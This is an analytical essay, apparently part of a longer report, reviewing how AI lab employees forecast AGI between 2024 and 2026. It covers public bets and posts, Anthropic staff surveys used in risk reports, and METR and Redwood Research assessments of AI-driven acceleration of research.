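None of the main deadlines had passed by early October 2026. Aschenbrenner's was less than three months away if "by 2027" meant the start of that year, and nearly 15 months away if it meant the end. The best evidence on his forecast comes from OpenAI, which announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later it announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. An intern does only part of a researcher's work, and OpenAI was judging its own system. Still, progress by September 2026 had kept Aschenbrenner's forecast plausible, which many of his critics in 2024 would not have expected.

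Kokotajlo has revised his forecast most often. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than people at everything around the end of 2027. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that his median forecast was 2029, and by November it had moved to the 2030s, according to the page *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

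| When Kokotajlo held or gave the forecast | Year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2021, as he later recalled | about 2030 |
| 2023, for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| June 2024 | 2027 |
| 2025, after *AI 2027* appeared | end of 2028 |
| September 2025 | 2029 |
| November 2025 | the 2030s |

In June 2024 he thought AGI was about three years away, and in November 2025 he thought it was at least four years away. He revised his estimates publicly, although the title of his best-known work gave him a reason not to. The last entry in the table predates OpenAI's announcements of September 2026 by ten months, and he may have changed his estimate again since then, given how often he revises it.

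Saunders's three years end in September 2027 if he was counting from the hearing, or earlier if he was repeating an estimate he made before he resigned. No single outcome can refute a 10% forecast, since the event should happen one time in ten. The shortest forecast Toner reported was one year, which ended in September 2025. Most people would say that forecast was wrong, though the answers to Cybernews's poll suggest that depends on how AGI is defined. Balwit's three years end in May 2027, and the five years in her title end in 2029.

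Brundage did the most to make his forecast checkable. On 30 December 2024 he made a public bet with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about generative AI, which they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They listed ten tasks, none of them physical, and agreed to let a panel of judges decide whether AI could do at least eight by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even on these stakes if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

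2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Each man also promised to donate his own amount whoever won, so the real contest is over who picks the charities, and Brundage could accept a lower chance if he thought Marcus's choice would also do some good. Even so, his confidence was far above that of other forecasters. An early 2025 version of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 of them giving him a 17% chance.

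The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three call for work at the level of a Pulitzer-winning book, an Oscar-winning screenplay and a Nobel-winning discovery, with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so it has to manage at least one of these three even if it does the other seven. The Millennium Prize proof comes closest so far. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery, and how much help the model had. When the bet was announced, one reader commented that these three tasks went well beyond AGI. If so, Brundage could lose even if AGI arrived on time.

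## Late 2024 and 2025: posts, podcasts and press interviews by serving staff

Employees who stayed at the labs also wrote about AGI, usually in short posts on X. In November 2024 one of them publicly described what his colleagues believed, which hardly any other serving employee has done.

### Noam Brown and the median researcher

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, helped create o1, the first of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He wrote in a post that he had heard people accuse Sam Altman of drumming up hype, but that from what he had seen, "everything he's saying matches the median view of @OpenAI researchers on the ground". People tend to remember the post as making the weaker claim that Altman's statements roughly matched that view.

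Altman had just told Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, in an interview that the path to AGI was now clear and that progress would be much faster than people appreciated. He also expected OpenAI to reach the fourth of its five capability levels, AI that can innovate, more easily than he had first thought. When Tan asked what excited him about 2025, he answered "AGI", which may have been a joke. Fortune (2025) later described him as saying that AGI might arrive that year.

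Brown's "everything" more likely referred to the general message than to that specific answer. If it included the answer, the median OpenAI researcher expected AGI by the end of 2025, but two months later Brown complained of "lots of vague AI hype" on social media and wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). If he meant only the general message, his post is evidence that most of the company's researchers thought they knew how to proceed and expected to move quickly, but it gives no year.

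Brown had no poll to go on, and he would have known his own team best. Suppose that 70% of the people working on reasoning models agreed with Altman, that 35% of other researchers did, and that the reasoning team was a fifth of the total. The share who agreed would be

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 42%

If half of Brown's acquaintances worked on reasoning, 52.5% of them would agree, and he would in good faith report a majority that did not exist. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning team had particular reason to be optimistic that autumn, because its method had just worked.

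He also had an interest in the matter, because OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion the month before and he was publicly defending his chief executive. His later complaint about hype makes him more credible, as does his earlier doubt that AGI would come soon. In late 2021 he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that it was more than a decade away, according to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview. His main reason was that nobody had a general way to improve models by giving them more computing power while they answered. He then worked on that problem, which explains why he changed his mind but also gave him a personal stake in the method's success.

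Some support came from Richard Ngo, a colleague with less reason to promote the company. He resigned that same month after three years of work on forecasting and governance, and told staff that unanswered questions about the past year had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. He still said in his farewell message that the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission was well on track.

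Other insiders were gloomier when they spoke to reporters. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* discussed a series of reports that month, based on sources inside the labs, that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had disappointed the company, especially at coding. Altman replied on X that there was no wall. Will Depue, who worked at OpenAI, joked that the only wall was "100% evaluation saturation", meaning that models were approaching perfect scores on the available tests.

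Both accounts can be accurate. The disappointing results came from pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, while Brown's confidence was based on work on models' reasoning. An employee could have told a reporter that Orion was a letdown and still agreed with Altman about AGI, so anonymous complaints about one model are weak evidence against Brown's claim.

### "We have already achieved AGI"

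On 6 December 2024, a day after OpenAI released the full version of o1, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI. In the post, which Windows Central reproduced, he conceded that the models were not "better than any human at any task" but called them "better than most humans at most tasks".

Kazemi, quoted in *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), also answered the objection that language models only follow recipes. He argued that nobody can really say what a trillion-parameter network can learn, and that science itself follows a recipe of observing, forming a hypothesis and verifying it. He thought the intuition that helps good scientists form better hypotheses came from trial and error, which a machine could also learn from.

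Kazemi's claim depends mostly on his standard, which compares o1 with most people. Most people can't draft a contract or read an X-ray, so a system can beat them at both and still be far worse than professionals. An engineer who compared o1 with professionals could have agreed with Kazemi about everything the model did and still put AGI ten years away. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, treated Kazemi's concession as a large caveat, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #94* that he strongly believed the claim was incorrect.

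In January 2025 Stephen McAleer, who worked on the safety of AI agents at OpenAI, joked that he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The Decoder took the remark to suggest that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. But the remark is weak evidence of when McAleer expected superintelligence to arrive, both because it was a joke and because OpenAI could know how to build it and still need many years to do so.

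Fortune (2025) reported that by 20 January some AI fans had interpreted teasers from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had secretly reached its goal. Brown wrote that OpenAI had "not yet achieved superintelligence". Altman, whose own posts had fed the excitement, wrote that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that his followers should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

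### Forecasts with dates

Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who had earlier worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, made dated predictions in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He argued that people were mistaking AI's current errors for its limits, much as many had underestimated Covid-19 while case numbers were still small.

His first piece of evidence was the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR had put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 137 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a working day of eight hours is

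*d* × log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.8*d* months

Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR had found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. The slower rate gives a date of roughly September 2026 for eight-hour tasks and the faster rate gives roughly March 2026, so his forecast falls between the two.

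That forecast came true early by METR's measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. METR had revised its tasks a month earlier, raising GPT-5's score to 214 minutes, so some of the increase came from the revision. A 50% success rate is well below what an employer would want from someone working unsupervised for a day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the horizon for easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, but much lower at a 90% success rate.

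Schrittwieser also forecast that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. He based this on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert. It uses 30 tasks from each occupation it covers, according to PPC Land's report on the essay. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten the experts in 70.9% of comparisons. He was right a year early if "match" means doing as well in these comparisons, but GDPval can't show whether a model could do the experts' jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praised the care that went into the benchmark but argued that tests of this kind are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do a job.

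Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, gave a nearer date on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025. He expected that by the end of that year software agents would be able to do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the end of 2025, and a later correction lowered recent scores by up to 20%. Even after that correction, the result exceeds Douglas's "couple of hours", though whether four or five hours is close to a junior engineer's day is open to judgment.

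In the same month, he said on the podcast of the investment firm Redpoint that it was nearly guaranteed that models able to automate any white-collar job would exist by 2027 or 2028, or by the end of the decade at the latest. This forecast is much closer to AGI than the one about coding, and it is too early to judge. Success on software doesn't automatically carry over to other work. Programmers can test code quickly and easily, and fast feedback makes a skill easy to train, whereas a lawyer's advice may take years to prove right or wrong.

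### Wider ranges and longer timelines

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025, did not predict a date. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, published that month, he wrote that he had "very wide error bars". He would not be surprised if language models could do most economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts within three to five years, or if after five years they had become better and cheaper in ordinary ways without causing major disruption. He thought it a mistake to rule out either outcome.

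Carlini and Douglas both took the fast outcome seriously but differed in how much probability they left for everything else. A staff poll that asked for one year would hide how much they had in common. Neither of Carlini's outcomes had been ruled out by October 2026, though the previous year's progress fits the first one better.

In mid-2025 Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote on X that AI able to improve itself would change everything, but extremely gradually, probably over a decade. He expected progress to vary between fields, and real-world experiments to limit how fast a system could learn. His post was about what follows once self-improvement starts, so he could have held a short timeline for AGI. But he expected the next stage to be slow even though he had worked on the company's reasoning models and had seen what McAleer and Kazemi had seen.

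Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left for the second time in February 2024, gave the best-known longer estimate. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents could not yet learn continually from experience and were poor at using computers. He thought these problems were solvable but hard, and he based the ten years on intuition from about fifteen years in the field. Soon afterwards he wrote on X that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at a typical San Francisco AI house party, which would mean the guests expected AGI in one to two years. He was exaggerating for effect, and the guests at such parties are not a sample of lab employees, but the remark suggests that people in that circle considered a ten-year forecast sceptical.

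80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but had completely reversed his view two months later, describing them as "alien tools". He had changed his mind about how useful agents were for programming. This weakens one of his reasons for expecting a long wait for AGI, but better coding agents do not remove the separate obstacle of continual learning.

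Yann LeCun's doubts went deeper. He rejected the method itself, partly because he thinks language models have a very limited grasp of logic, The Decoder reported. But LeCun, who held his post at Meta until late 2025, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so his views can't be treated as a sample of Meta's staff, just as Altman's can't for OpenAI. Karpathy is also far better known than an ordinary employee, and Brown was already famous for building AI that beat professional poker players. Less prominent staff with long timelines are hard to find in the public record. They also had less to gain from posting, since a prediction that AGI is far off rarely makes news unless it comes from someone famous.

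In late 2025 Brown wrote on X that leading researchers agreed more than the public debate suggested. He thought most of them believed that existing methods were enough for a huge economic impact, that AGI or superintelligence probably needed further breakthroughs, and that these would probably come within 20 years. His examples were famous scientists and executives, a different group from the one in his 2024 post. "Within 20 years" is much less urgent than Altman's tone in his interview. The claim that AGI probably needs further breakthroughs also conflicts with the view of Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the fundamentals were already in place.

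Brown kept revising his view of the models as they improved. In 2026 he said GPT-5.6 was better at AI research than most human interns (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research Than Most Human Interns*).

### What reporters heard

Journalists can speak to employees who never post. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.* (2025), Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that every week he met engineers and entrepreneurs working on AI who told him that world-shaking change was just around the corner. He did not say how many of them worked at frontier labs or what dates they gave. His sample may also be skewed, because people who expect no dramatic change seldom seek out a technology columnist.

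A Platformer reporter met a similar crowd in November 2024 at the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for engineers from big technology companies, safety researchers, academics and former officials. The agenda included the question of when to expect AGI. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the reporter described the event as full of existential dread and could not recall anyone saying that AI development should speed up. This is surprising because some attendees were paid to speed it up, and it probably reflects who chose to attend.

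Matteo Wong visited Anthropic for The Atlantic, and his article, *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (2026), opens with Sam Bowman, a safety researcher there, telling him that things were moving "uncomfortably fast". The remark is more informative than a marketing slogan because it expresses unease about the company's own field. But Bowman was describing the pace of progress, and someone who expects AGI in two years could find it uncomfortably fast, as could someone who expects AGI in ten years but thinks society needs twenty to prepare.

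At OpenAI, the language of AGI had spread far beyond the researchers. Fortune reported that the head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", and that Sutskever had led researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!". Such rituals make employees' statements harder to interpret, because people may join in because they believe AGI is close or just because they like their colleagues. By August 2025 Altman was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term, and talk of it in Silicon Valley had cooled. If employees' public statements followed this trend, some of the apparent change in their timelines during 2025 reflected a change in what was normal to say.

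### Differences between companies

Anthropic was the only large lab with an official short timeline. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it said it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It defined powerful AI as systems with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. At least two of its staff were more cautious. Six months later, Schrittwieser forecast only that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, and Carlini's range included the possibility of no revolution at all.

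An outside researcher also thought the official forecast was too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that events would clearly prove the forecast wrong by mid-2027. The article still predicted very impressive systems by early 2027, which might double the speed of research engineering at frontier labs and would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day.

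Google DeepMind's safety researchers were more cautious in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Rohin Shah and about 30 colleagues. They were highly uncertain about timelines but thought it plausible that by 2030 AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Every author had to accept the paper's wording, so their individual views on how likely this was may have differed widely.

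Opinion among Meta's researchers changed between January and December 2025 because the staff changed, even if no individual had changed their mind. LeCun's scepticism had long shaped opinion in the research division, but that summer the company created Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired heavily from its rivals. Wei was among those who moved there from OpenAI.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, often forecasts when AGI will arrive, but detailed public timelines from his employees in this period are hard to find. In February 2025 an xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, posted a personal ranking of AI models by coding ability that placed the company's forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. This may help explain the lack of public timelines, since his colleagues could reasonably have concluded that a sceptical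 post about AGI was not worth the risk.

There is almost as little evidence from Chinese labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime, and that even people inside the company did not agree on a roadmap. Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, gave something closer to an employee's forecast at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He expected AI to be good enough to take over some human work within 5 to 10 years, and thought it could take over the rest within 10 to 20. That is much slower than Douglas's forecast, but Chen was talking about jobs actually lost, which may come years after AI is able to do them. He was also speaking at a state-backed event.

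Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. His forecast was about competition between companies, so it doesn't show when he expected AGI.

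## August 2025 to November 2026: staff surveys used to judge how capable a model is

While some lab employees were posting forecasts on X, Anthropic was asking its staff the narrower question of whether a new model could do the job of a junior researcher. It used the answers to help decide how much risk the model posed.

Labs normally judge a model's abilities with automated tests, which set tasks that a computer can score. These tests stop being useful once models score near the maximum, because a slightly better model and a far better one get the same result. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its tests of how well a model could work on its own had reached that point. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

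### One model and three months

The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. It assumed modest improvements to the model's scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The question did not cover later models, so an employee who expected the next Claude to replace every junior researcher at the company should still have answered "unlikely" if they doubted that Opus 4.6 could replace one.

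The answers bear on timelines all the same, though much more in one direction than the other. Junior researchers at Anthropic help to build the next model, so a model that could replace them would be a large step towards AI R&D automation. A confident "yes" from well-informed staff would be a reason to expect AGI soon. A "no" is only weak evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose an employee thinks there is an even chance that some AI will be able to replace a junior researcher within *m* months, and that the chance is the same in each month until it happens. Even if the question had covered every future model, that employee's probability for the next three months would be

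1 − 2^(−3/*m*)

This gives 8% if *m* is two years and 29% if it is only six months. Both employees would have to answer "unlikely".

### What engineers expected of their own jobs

In an earlier study, Anthropic had asked staff to look further ahead. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results that December (Anthropic, 2025). Posts in the company's Slack channels brought in 68 of the responses. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people across 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic acknowledged that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The answers were also not anonymous, because the first item on the form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Engineers who found Claude useless therefore had to say so under their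 own names to their employer, which sells it.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. One in seven reported that Claude had more than doubled their productivity. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They mostly kept design decisions and strategic thinking for themselves, though many said this division of work kept changing as the models improved.

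The form ended with two questions: what percentage of the respondent's work would involve Claude in 12 months, and what percentage they could fully delegate to it by then. The answers were short-range forecasts of automation from people who used the tools every day. Anthropic's published results do not appear to include them, so outsiders cannot check how accurate they were. Anthropic could check, because it has the respondents' names and could ask them the same questions again.

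Later evidence gives a rough check on these answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026, put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%. An engineer who had predicted that Claude would be involved in nearly all their work was therefore probably close, at least for coding. Forecasts that engineers would fully delegate a large share of their work look less accurate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR heard at Anthropic in autumn 2026 that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant rather than autonomously. This evidence is inconclusive, since a person may have specified and checked every line that Claude wrote.

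In the interviews, many engineers said it was "hard to say" what their careers would look like in a few years. One was optimistic about the short term but thought that in the long term AI would "end up doing everything". Another felt that they were coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job. Others were more cheerful. Some expected to manage AI agents, including one who expected to be responsible for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

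None of the published remarks includes a date. The engineer who expected AI to do everything was describing something at least as demanding as AGI, but "the long term" could be five years or thirty. Those who expected to manage agents evidently thought people would still be needed for some time, but didn't say how long. Anthropic reported that uncertainty about careers was widespread, which fits a short timeline as well as a long one, since even someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 may not know what job they will have in 2029.

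### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

The survey on Opus 4.6 was much smaller, but far more depended on it. Eleven of the 16 respondents first chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic sent direct messages to the other five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers posed by its models, that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

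METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report, with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up messages, and found the statement inaccurate. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate wording was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer the question. METR (2026) published its review in May in two versions, the second of which omits this complaint because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

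The answer scale was a bigger problem. The lowest option, "Unlikely", covered everything from 0 to just under 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 1% or 40%. A 40% chance of a capability that Anthropic treats as a warning sign would not be reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage.

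The form also encouraged staff to answer "no". It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input on whether to rule ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter safeguards, so respondents knew that a "yes" could create work for their colleagues. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who did expect to see them had to contradict the form.

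Anthropic checked only the answers that made the model look capable, so it would not have caught the opposite misreading among the other eleven respondents. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though nothing in the summaries it saw suggested strong pressure in this case. It rated the follow-up, the framing and the small sample as minor issues, and the answer scale as a significant one.

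METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the survey, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. METR also thought that Anthropic had chosen the wrong threshold, because AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could speed up progress enormously without automating research completely.

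The first answers may be more useful than the final ones for learning what staff think. Five of the 16 respondents did not pick "unlikely" when they first read the question. If Anthropic's explanation is right, some of them had a lower standard in mind and may have thought that Opus 4.6 would soon do much, but not all, of a junior researcher's job. But 16 people are far too few to represent a workforce of thousands.

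### Misjudging one's own speed

METR had another reason to distrust the survey. In early 2025 it ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers did real tasks on their own projects, and it randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In its May report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) put this error at about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group in that survey for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspected that they had the experiment in mind. If so, people's estimates depend partly on what they have read about such estimates.

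The experiment used the tools of early 2025 and became harder to repeat as those tools improved. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of developers in a later round said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This removed the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought its new estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. The original result is good evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their work, but it does not show that current tools slow anyone down.

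Anthropic had a partial reply in its August 2025 study. Its engineers tended not to give Claude the kind of work that had slowed METR's developers, such as tasks in large, complex code bases that depend on unwritten knowledge. The number of code changes each engineer merged per day had also risen by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, roughly in line with the reported 50% gain in productivity. But more code does not always mean more value, and respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, some of it nice-to-have extras.

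The same difficulty affects an estimate that METR (2026) published in July. One of its researchers inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code output that AI had more than doubled what the company's researchers could accomplish. According to the post, this could be wrong because AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, or because researchers may produce code for fun that adds nothing to their research. Anthropic's internal data could help settle this.

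### The fourfold claim

On 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. It included a staff survey in which the productivity gain was about fourfold. By then the company was also using a different test of danger: whether AI had doubled the overall pace of AI progress. It judged that Mythos Preview was well short of this and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed.

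Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what "fourfold" meant. The figure could be true but fairly unimportant if it meant that employees would take four times as long to do last week's work without AI. For example, an engineer might have Claude make twenty charts in an hour that would have taken her four hours by hand, but without Claude she would have made only the two she needed.

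Redwood was more interested in a stronger meaning, which it calls serial labour acceleration. This is the factor by which a company would have to speed up all its employees, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI completely. Redwood estimated how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster staff do not produce proportionally faster research. With the amount of computing power held constant, Redwood's formula for a gain of *L* is

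speed of algorithmic research = *L*^0.55

It attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace becomes

overall pace = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

A fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a gain of about 5.3 times doubles its pace. On this model, Anthropic was already close to its own danger threshold if the fourfold figure had the stronger meaning. Redwood was unsure of the exponent and considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 at the low end of that range and 2.1 at the high end, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could depend on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

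Redwood did not believe the fourfold figure in this sense. It guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. It also guessed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. Learning that the gain was fourfold would have cut Redwood's median forecast for AI that automates coding from 4 years to about 1.3, and its median for AI that matches people at AI research from 5 years to about 2.5. Most of that change would have come from learning that AI was already further along than Redwood had thought. Redwood expected that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if they learned that the gain was much smaller than they believed.

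Redwood's analysis is the clearest published link between staff productivity surveys and beliefs about AGI. An employee who overestimates how much Claude helps may expect AGI too early as a result, even without wishful thinking about the technology's future.

Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. It also preferred a survey of employees who understood the different meanings of uplift (the gain from working with AI) and were interested in forecasting, even if they were not typical of the staff. Such a survey would probably measure uplift better but be less representative of what ordinary employees believe.

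Anthropic also relied on its employees' word when it considered whether AI had caused Mythos Preview's large improvement over earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. Researchers also have a motive to believe that they, rather than AI, were responsible for a breakthrough.

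### METR inside Anthropic

Later system cards estimated the overall pace of progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, estimated that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast. Infobae reports that the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put the figure at 1.7 times.

METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October it examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, and internal surveys in which teams reported how much AI helped their work, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many test scores, which had risen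 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that different ways of analysing the test scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, on which models may be improving faster than on other tasks.

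Employees' reports about their own productivity were far more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae gives the figure as "up to" 12, which would make it a maximum, not an average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

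| When, or for which model | Productivity gain reported by staff | Estimated pace of AI progress compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.5× | not given | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 4× | well short of 2× | Redwood Research, METR |
| Mythos 5, mid-2026 | about 6× | not given | The Indian Express |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | not given | at least 1.5× | Zvi Mowshowitz |
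| October 2026 | about 12× | about 2× | The Indian Express |

The two columns of figures measure different things, and the polls behind the first column used different questions and respondents. Redwood's formula helps indicate whether both columns can be right. A twelvefold gain in the strong sense would make progress almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. With the lowest exponent Redwood considers plausible, the same gain would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, a little below METR's central estimate. The measured pace therefore does not prove that employees were exaggerating. Much of the evidence from 2025 suggests that they did exaggerate the gain, but they were right that it was large and growing.

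Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had taken place. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

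METR had become less comfortable about Anthropic's safety thresholds since the spring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who had moved to METR since her discussion with Kokotajlo, went further. She thought Anthropic appeared to have passed the point it called dramatic acceleration.

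The investigation also bears on whether lab employees know things that outsiders do not, which Saunders and Brundage had seemed to disagree about in 2024. METR's estimate was 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, because it included newer, unreleased models. On this measure, seeing those models gave a real but small advantage. The redacted evidence may show a bigger one. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. Some employees had presumably shortened theirs months earlier, after working with the same models.

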